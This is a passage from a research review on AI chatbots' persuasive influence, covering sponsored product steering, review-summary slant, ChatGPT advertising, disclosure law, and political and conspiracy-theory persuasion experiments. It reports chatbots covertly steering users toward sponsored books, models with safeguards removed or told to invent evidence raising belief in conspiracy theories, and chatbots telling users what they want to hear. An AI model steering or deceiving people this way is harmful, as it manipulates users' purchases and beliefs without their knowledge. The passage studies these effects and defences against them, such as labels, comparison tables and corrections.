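After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the named books that were sponsored. Someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

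The overall score is the share of people who reported bias multiplied by the share of the books they named that were sponsored. In the chat persuasion group, 22.3% of people reported bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives a score of 17.9%. Most people therefore did not notice the bias, but those who did could usually identify which book the chatbot was promoting. In the concealed group, 14.6% reported bias and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored.

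The score does not include a false-alarm rate, because no group used an honest version of the system without sponsored books. The placement groups allow a rough estimate. Searchers who reported bias were right about only 24.4% of the books they named, hardly better than guessing. Dividing the searchers' overall score by that figure suggests that about 12% of them reported bias, and the same calculation gives about 10% for chat placement. If roughly one person in ten reports bias without being able to identify it, the 14.6% in the concealed group is not much higher.

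Searchers saw a list of rival books and still missed the promotion. A list shows the order of the books, but not whether someone paid for a position. Missing the promotion did these searchers little harm because the placement barely changed what they chose.

The labelled group's score of 35.1% doesn't show that two-thirds of people overlooked the "Sponsored" labels. The survey asked about bias and steering, and some people may have seen the labels without regarding them as bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's recommendations.

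### Why labels helped so little

The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47 after correction for multiple comparisons). By a rough calculation without that correction, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may have helped somewhat. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the labelled group took part in a separate study, about two weeks after the unlabelled group.

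Even so, more than half of the people shown labels chose a sponsored book, about twice the share in the chat placement group. In the economists' model of a sponsored adviser, people who know the adviser's policy discount its advice. These participants knew the chatbot would promote some books and could see which ones, but as a group they discounted its advice very little.

One reason may be that a label doesn't supply the information the chatbot left out about the other books. Readers who see "Sponsored" above an enthusiastic paragraph can be sceptical of it, but they still have only a flat sentence about each alternative. Some models also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

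Another, more innocent explanation is that all of the books came from lists of readers' favourites, so people had little reason to avoid one just because it was sponsored. A label might matter more if sponsored products were often worse or more expensive.

### What changed after the debriefing

The researchers also measured how much people valued the book they had picked by asking each person to choose between it and $1 in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group chose the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

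After the debriefing, the share who kept their book fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance. It fell by 3.2 points with chat placement and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. If roughly 35% of people had kept their book at first, a 5-point fall means about one in seven of them changed their minds. The fall was just as large in the labelled group, so people in that group apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

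Salvi and colleagues conclude from the similar keep rates that the chatbots created real conviction. The rates suggest that persuaded people were about as happy with their books as everyone else, which is some evidence that the steering did them no great harm. But about two-thirds of people in every group gave up a book worth around $7 for $1. Most of them can't have cared much which book they got, and people are probably easier to steer when they have no strong preference. The homeowner about to spend thousands on a heating system may be more careful, although they know less about heat pumps than a keen reader knows about novels.

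The experiment is also not a pure test of a single answer, because the chatbot displayed several books side by side. People could compare five descriptions, but the same model had written all of them, and the researchers had asked people not to search elsewhere. The results therefore show that a choice of products protects people little when one interested party describes them all. The experiment did not test how much a rival's descriptions would have helped.

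Real advertising could be more or less effective than this. The sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas an advertiser would try to reach people who already wanted something similar. But people who use the same shopping assistant for months might become suspicious of it.

### Slant that nobody paid for

A chatbot can also influence purchases when no sponsor is involved. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a language model's summaries of those reviews. People who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews.

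The university's announcement describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy. The difference is 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 60% over the original rate.

However, the researchers deliberately picked summaries that had changed the framing drastically, for example from negative to positive. The model changed the sentiment in 26.5% of all the summaries they examined. If only those summaries affected buyers, and all of them did so as strongly as the chosen examples, the average increase would be about 8 points. People also only said what they would buy and did not spend any money.

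The models were mostly small, and the best-known one, GPT-3.5, is several years old, so current chatbots may summarise reviews more faithfully. The researchers tried 18 methods of reducing the models' faults, but none worked consistently.

This kind of slant would be hard for a reader to detect. Asking who profits can help when there is a sponsor, but here nobody had set the model up to favour the product. Reading a few of the original reviews would have exposed the change.

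### Advertisements inside the reply

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested advertisements placed within a chatbot's sentences. Its 179 participants used a chatbot whose replies contained no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. They had difficulty detecting the advertisements, and they rated the replies more highly when the advertisements were unlabelled. If that pattern holds in real products, a company that labels its advertisements could get lower ratings than one that doesn't.

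People object much more strongly when asked in advance about advertisements in chatbot replies. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, of whom 64.6% considered them unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable. More than a third of the written comments raised concerns about trust and objectivity, and one person worried about making biased choices without realising it. The sample was very small, but the contrast with *Ads that Talk Back* suggests that people's objections protect them only if they can tell that a reply contains an advertisement.

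Adding advertisements to chatbot replies is technically easy. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects people's judgements of such replies, describes a separate tool, PILA, that rewrites a finished answer to include sponsored content. The chatbot itself needs no changes, so an operator could deliver a steered reply even if the model is honest.

Advertising can also enter through the outside tools that chatbots use to look things up or make bookings. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined tools that return advertisements to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). If a tool returns an unlabeled advertisement, the chatbot may not be able to identify it as one, and so can't warn the user.

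### Asking the chatbot for a comparison

Users may have a simple defence against some of this steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who gave 23 models a mild instruction to favour sponsored flights. Most recommended one that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated this test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials for each model and experiment, then added short requests that a user could make. The most effective was a prompt of roughly twenty words asking for a comparison table. With it, the open-source models recommended a sponsored option 47 times less often on average, and the two OpenAI models stopped recommending one entirely.

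This result is better than one would expect from the same chatbot under the same instruction, probably because a table gives every option the same columns. That makes it harder for the chatbot to describe one flight at length and neglect another, and it lets the user see both prices side by side. In the book experiment, flat descriptions and selective caveats were the tactics most closely linked to sponsored choices, and a table makes both harder to use.

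The tests used models and no human participants, so they don't show how many people would think to ask for a table or how carefully they would read it. The operator's instruction was also mild. A stricter one could require the chatbot to leave competitors out of any table, in which case the homeowner would get a comparison of three tariffs from one energy supplier.

### How advertising works in ChatGPT

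OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would introduce advertisements in ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that they would appear at the bottom of answers for US users on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are clearly labeled and visibly separate from the answer, and they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. They are not supposed to appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day, and more expensive plans have no ads.

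OpenAI matches advertisements to the current conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that companies supply hints about relevant topics and set the maximum they will pay. An auction then selects an advertisement, taking into account its relevance and the bid. In this type of auction, the winner pays a price based on the next-best bid. OpenAI recommends that companies that pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

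The homeowner could see an installer's advertisement under an answer about boilers and heat pumps. OpenAI mentions people "planning a renovation" in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), an August announcement aimed partly at advertisers.

The advertising business has grown quickly, and by the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that advertisements were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, although not all of them see advertisements.

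This design is closer to the placement groups in the book experiment than to the persuasion groups, because the model that answers the question isn't told to sell anything. It is also more open than those groups, whose sponsored books had no labels. The book experiment gives little reason to think that an advertisement in this position changes many decisions.

Newer formats come closer to persuasion. In September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. People who click on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. In its August announcement, OpenAI had promised to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. The Next Web (2026) warned in April that conversational advertisements could blur the line between commercial and other content.

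People reach Sponsored Agents by clicking on an advertisement after ChatGPT has given them an answer, so they have some reason to expect a sales pitch and an earlier answer to compare it with. In the experiment, by contrast, a single labelled chatbot acted as both adviser and salesperson. But a Sponsored Agent can still hold a long, personal conversation, and the labels in the experiment did little to weaken the effect of that kind of persuasion.

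### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether ChatGPT's advertisements are labelled and separate from its answers by looking at many of them. In an audit published in August 2026 and described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. The advertisements were clearly separate from the text of the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

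The researchers also found that accounts they designed to represent people with lower incomes saw more advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of household income, or about a third over $20,000. They could not tell why. The simulated people may have had different conversations, or advertisers may have wanted different audiences, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer users.

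It is much harder to check whether advertising influences the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that separate models and code handle advertisements. One model suggests candidates, an auction sets the price and placement, and another model writes a neutral introduction for each advertisement. If this account is accurate, advertisers cannot directly change an answer. But outsiders can't inspect the code or the instructions, and a reader who sees a favourable answer about a company can't tell whether advertising influenced it.

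An audit could still look for signs of influence. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after a company starts advertising, and check whether it recommends the company more often. They could also compare answers from free accounts with those from paid accounts that carry no advertisements. Neither test would be conclusive, because OpenAI updates its models and may offer different ones on different plans. The web pages that ChatGPT retrieves could also change, and a company may attract more press coverage when it starts advertising.

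OpenAI has reported that advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the chatbot's answers are independent of the advertisements, because people in the book experiment were more satisfied with the chatbots than with search even when the chatbots were steering them.

### What other companies have chosen

Google puts advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. They come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compared companies' official positions in May 2026. But Fortune reported that in January, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for advertisements in its chatbot, Gemini.

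Perplexity, an AI search company, lets users view and buy products within its service. Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements that the user did not ask for. Users can easily see whether there are sponsored links, but an outsider would find the promise about influence as hard to verify as OpenAI's.

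Retailers' own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, have a more obvious conflict of interest. A retailer can earn more from some products than from others, so it has a reason to steer customers even if nobody buys an advertisement. A sponsorship label would not reveal that reason.

### What disclosure rules require

The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. In a 2015 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, explained how the ban applies to advertisements that look like independent content. If consumers could otherwise mistake an advertisement for something else, the company must clearly and prominently disclose that it is an advertisement.

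The EU has more specific rules. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from presenting paid promotion as editorial content without making the payment clear, and from providing search results without disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement, identify who is behind it and give the main reasons a user is seeing it. It defines platforms as services that store and publish material for their users, so it may not cover every chatbot. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not whether someone has paid to influence its answers.

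These rules would forbid much of the hidden promotion in the book experiment. They would do less about the version with a warning and labels, because it gave people roughly the information that disclosure rules require. Regulators could still use the general bans on misleading consumers, but they would have to show that a particular set of answers was misleading, and a chatbot can word its answer differently for every customer.

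Salvi and colleagues think labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating the system that makes recommendations from the one that sells, having independent auditors examine system prompts, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use. OpenAI says its current advertising system is separate in this way, so an independent audit of that separation would give users better evidence than a label on each advertisement.

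## Experiments on political and factual beliefs

Chatbots can change what people believe as well as what they buy. In some experiments on politics and disputed facts, researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade people, while in others it only summarised or discussed a topic. The first kind shows what an operator who wants to persuade users could achieve, and the second is closer to what happens when someone looks something up.

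### Historical summaries that shifted opinions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues at Yale and Rutgers tested whether an ordinary factual summary can change opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a 1968 campaign by students who wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of people of colour.

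Some participants read text from Wikipedia, while others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a "historian and teacher" without taking a side. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

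Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries, 3.67 for readers of the deliberately liberal summaries and 3.36 for readers of the conservative ones. Relative to Wikipedia, the ordinary summaries therefore had about half the effect of the liberal ones.

A difference of 0.1 is small. It is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a single step along the scale, or about 14% of a standard deviation (d = 0.14). Shu and colleagues describe it as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, partly because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5. When they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary summaries had no significant effect on any group.

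The main experiment can't show which text was slanted, because Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline and every group read a summary. Further tests suggest that the model contributed, since GPT-4o also tended to give liberal framings of similar events without the instruction to write as a historian. Either way, someone who read only one account could not have known that another accurate account would have left them with a slightly different opinion.

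The same thing can happen in speech. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK spent about ten minutes discussing aloud with GPT-4o whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The experiment had 616 participants, including a comparison group who only recorded their own views. When the researchers gave the model no position, people's opinions still moved in a pro-feminist direction. When they told it to hold a position, opinions moved towards that position, and moved further if the position was pro-feminist.

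The model softened or avoided disagreement in nearly every conversation. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not linked to how far their opinions moved, so users can't use a chatbot's agreeableness to judge how much it has influenced them. The experiment covered only one topic and one model.

### Influence that resembles public deliberation

Unrequested influence is not necessarily harmful, because someone may change their mind after learning something relevant. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared chatbots with deliberative polls to judge whether influence is harmful without deciding which political opinions are right. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions competing experts and discusses policies in small groups. The organisers measure participants' opinions before and after.

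The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier polls, which covered 65 of them on subjects such as energy, taxes and the behaviour of chatbots. A control group talked about travel. Nobody told the chatbots to persuade, and about 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

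Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so the discussion seems to have caused it. This is some evidence that ordinary chatbots influence people much as informed discussion would. But Hewitt and colleagues warn that a similar direction doesn't prove that people changed their minds for similar reasons.

The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbots left it essentially unchanged. One possible reason is that poll participants hear opposing views from people who hold them. Hewitt and colleagues suggest another reason, that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test it.

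The six chatbots had very similar effects on opinion, although participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Asking a second chatbot about a policy may therefore influence a person's opinion in much the same way as asking the first. Audits compare the answers of public chatbots directly, so they can show how many of the chatbots share a slant.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade voters

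Models have larger effects when they are instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the biggest set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

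The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and Grok-3 by 9.1, although both were probably larger models. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

They also compared eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, so few people could have checked that many claims as they talked.

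Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so an operator doesn't need to know much about a user to influence them. It doesn't need the largest model either. The researchers took a small, freely available model and trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of an older version of GPT-4o.

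Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that a model combining all the most persuasive settings had an estimated effect of 16 points on average, and 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but David Rand, a senior author of the work, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of accurate ones.

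Most of this persuasion doesn't require a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also showed some people a single 200-word message, which is closer to one chatbot answer. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive, so the message alone had about 66% to 71% of their effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of controversial issues in the US, in which neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

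#### Candidates and elections

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about most issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted around national elections in three countries. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

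The model had more effect on people who opposed its candidate than on those who already supported the candidate, partly because committed supporters had little room to move up the scale. The effect was also larger when the conversation was about policy instead of personality. In Massachusetts, where the model argued about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. Voters probably had less settled opinions about the proposal than about Trump or Harris.

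Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because a two-point rise on a scale of support doesn't mean that 2% of people changed their vote, and because participants had agreed to spend several minutes with the chatbot. The shift towards the chatbot's position is more striking because, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

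Lin and colleagues told the model to stick to facts, and most of its claims were accurate. But in all three countries, it made more inaccurate claims when arguing for candidates on the right. Rand adds in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument can mislead by omission even when all its claims are accurate.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

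If true claims were more convincing than false ones, readers would have some protection even when they couldn't check them. Jones and colleagues found only a modest advantage for true claims, mostly among people who were already confident and right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested for this advantage in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by having chatbots argue both sides of the same question.

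The four experiments had 3,996 American participants. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Most started near the middle of the scale. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the person rated their belief again. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. The second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards but instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, and the share of the chatbot's checkable claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

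| Chatbot | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

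Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o moved people towards a conspiracy theory about as far as it moved them away from one. The three newer models in the table also had large effects in both directions, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. Of these three, Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini 3 Pro made the largest share and raised it the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign in these results that false claims are especially persuasive.

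In the first experiment, the accurate chatbot more often produced large changes in belief, an advantage the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading chatbot persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while the accurate one persuaded a smaller number to largely abandon it.

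In the first experiment, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against the theory. They also said it had told them more that was new and found it more collaborative, but they rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after the misleading one (0.52 points against 0.37 on a seven-point scale). In the second experiment, that difference was not quite statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that hearing a one-sided case for a probably false theory did not lower people's trust in AI.

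Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked the misleading chatbot partly because it agreed with something they already found plausible. The researchers chose participants who were unsure, so the experiments don't show how easily a chatbot could persuade a firm sceptic.

#### What people would share

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking a theory clearly affected sharing more than promoting it did. Among participants who heard the case against a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 increased sharing in favour of a theory by only about 9 points each, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

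People may be more careful about what they say in public because a false claim could hurt their reputation. However, these were mock posts that nobody published. Such caution also would not protect someone who acts privately on a false belief.

### Corrections and instructions to be accurate

After the second belief rating, Costello and colleagues told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot had misled them. A new conversation then corrected the chatbot's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below the first rating. The result in the second experiment was similar.

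One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and initially rated their belief at 49 out of 100. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o gave them invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

Corrections therefore work, at least when they come immediately, address the exact claims that misled the person and include an admission that the first chatbot was misleading. Ordinary users get none of this unless they look for or come across another source. The large swings in both directions could also mean that unsure people tend to follow whichever chatbot they spoke to last.

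The accuracy instruction in the third experiment required no effort from the user. It cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from the approximately 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began arguing against it while setting out the facts. People's belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations.

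The model could still mislead with accurate claims by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. When it did argue for a theory under the accuracy instruction, its effect was about 64% as large as the standard model's.

The results for GPT-5.2 show that a developer can make a model more resistant to instructions to promote a conspiracy theory. In the fourth experiment, it followed such instructions in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, even though its instructions allowed it to make things up. But the other three newer models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

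### Why people argue back less

Arguing back gives a person some protection against persuasion, because it can expose a weak point or bring their own reasons to mind. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments on whether people argue back less with a chatbot. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another person and others believed they were talking to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position.

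People argued less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and they were more persuaded. The replies came from the same kind of model in both groups, so better arguments can't explain the difference. In pilot studies, people said an AI was harder to persuade than a human. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. People have less reason to object to what the other side says if they can't change its mind.

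The researchers assigned the label at random, so there is solid evidence that it caused the differences between the groups. They did not randomize how much people argued, so it is less certain that arguing less led people to be persuaded more. People might also defend a political conviction more readily than a preference about exercise.

Other comparisons of AI and human persuaders give mixed results. The advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues were ordinary participants, which left open whether experts would do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI also had an advantage over experts. But *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of earlier research that found AI and human communicators about equally persuasive overall. The analysis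 also found that AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do than at changing their attitudes.

People may still discount an AI that disagrees with them. In the first two conspiracy experiments, participants thought less of the arguments from the chatbot that challenged a theory they found plausible, but it changed their beliefs about as much as the more agreeable chatbot did. A low opinion of a chatbot's arguments may reduce its influence, but doesn't reliably remove it.

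### Learning as much as from a search engine

The experiments with persuasive instructions show how persuasive chatbots can be, but most people who ask about politics are looking for information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots provide it. In the main experiment, 1,147 UK participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again.

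Doing research increased people's belief in the true statements and reduced their belief in the false ones. The improvement was almost the same with both tools, whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for people using the other tool.

This is direct evidence against the idea that replacing a list of sources with a chatbot must leave people less informed. The estimated difference between the tools was close to zero, but this doesn't quite prove that they are equally good, because the margin of error was wider than the range that Luettgau and colleagues had set in advance as too small to matter. By a rough reading of their figures, a chatbot's benefit could have been anywhere from a third smaller to a half larger than a search engine's.

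The experiment also helps to interpret the Yale result, because researching these topics moved people towards progressive opinions by about the same amount with a search engine as with a chatbot. A shift in opinion after using a chatbot therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot was slanted, or that a list of sources would have had a different effect.

In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a measurable difference to what people learned. Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects, but they measured something different, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Luettgau and colleagues picked at random which side the persuasive model supported, so it could have pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, with the effects cancelling out.

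Luettgau and colleagues note that they did not test the newest chatbots, which can usually search the web, and that search engines now often show AI summaries. Participants had a clear research task and about ten minutes for each topic. Someone who asks one quick question and reads one answer might learn less.

### Warnings about political bias

A warning might restore some of the caution that people lose when they talk to a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The model's task was to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

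Before the conversation, one group saw no warning. A second read that AI systems in general can be biased, and a third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A fourth saw the same party warning and information about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans in this group read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

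Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the party warning and by 0.86 with the stronger version, which reduced persuasion by 28%. Among people who had strongly held the belief, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger one. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the general warning about bias had no measurable effect.

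Warnings of this kind can make people reject accurate answers. The chatbot gave truthful arguments for the view most economists hold, and people who had read the stronger warning learned less from it. They also trusted AI less afterwards and were less willing to use it again to test their opinions. However, the chatbot still had about three-quarters of its persuasive effect, so most people did not dismiss it altogether.

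The experiment can't show whether the warning would have done more good than harm overall, because it had no group in which the chatbot misled people. Liao and Sundar's test of a checking tool, by contrast, used only false health claims. A useful warning would make people resist bad answers more than good ones, and neither experiment tested that. The "Sponsored" labels on books did little to reduce persuasion, which suggests that people react more strongly to a political opponent than to a commercial interest, although the label and warning experiments differed in many other ways.

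Warnings can be slanted too. Republicans and Democrats read separate sets of true facts about the same company, and both groups became more likely to think that its chatbot was biased against them.

The people who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. This fits Tomaino's explanation that arguing back reduces persuasion. But arguing back does not guarantee better judgement, since these people were defending a belief that most economists consider wrong.

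### One conversation and months of use

Nearly all of these experiments measured the effect of a single session. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the Yale study, suggests in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that its modest effects could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment did not test it, and the follow-ups by Hackenburg and Lin and their colleagues can't show whether this happens.

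Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each moves their opinion 1 point in the same direction, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. If the remainder keeps shrinking at the same rate, the total shift never reaches 1.7 points, however long they continue. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total after twelve conversations is 5.4 points. A follow-up at one month would find 40% in both cases. Repeated conversations might also have less effect each time, because the person has heard the arguments before.

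Carrillo and colleagues ran one of the few studies that look beyond a single session. They had 770 Italians hold four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. People's conviction in their original position stayed fairly stable, which is evidence against a rapid build-up of persuasion. Those who trusted language models more were more likely to report a change of opinion.

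Even so, participants had only four conversations over about three weeks, far fewer than daily users would have. They reported their own changes of opinion and may not have noticed some of them. The website encouraged them to challenge the model by offering ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" If people are easier to persuade when they don't argue back, those prompts may have made participants more resistant than ordinary users. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations.

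When Costello and colleagues combined their four experiments, they found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Regular use could make people harder to influence, but they did not assign anyone to use AI frequently, so frequent users may have been different to begin with.

Short experiments also control what people read, but over several months, users choose their other sources. They may hear the other side from friends or the news, which would weaken the chatbot's influence. They may also get used to asking a chatbot first and stop visiting the sources that would have contradicted it. An experiment that gives everyone a chatbot for ten minutes can't measure that change in habits.

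## Audits of what public chatbots say and whose interests show

Persuasion experiments show how a slanted answer can affect its readers, but in many of them the researchers told the chatbot what to argue. Researchers use audits to find out what public chatbots say without such instructions. They ask several chatbots the same questions and compare the answers. An audit can show how the single reply a user sees would have differed with another chatbot, wording, language or date.

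### Advice for voters who don't exist

Stephanie Brandl and colleagues audited chatbots in Denmark in February and March 2026, around the time of a general election. They created fictitious voters from the answers that real candidates had given to an election quiz, according to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release about the study. They then asked several chatbots which party each voter should support.

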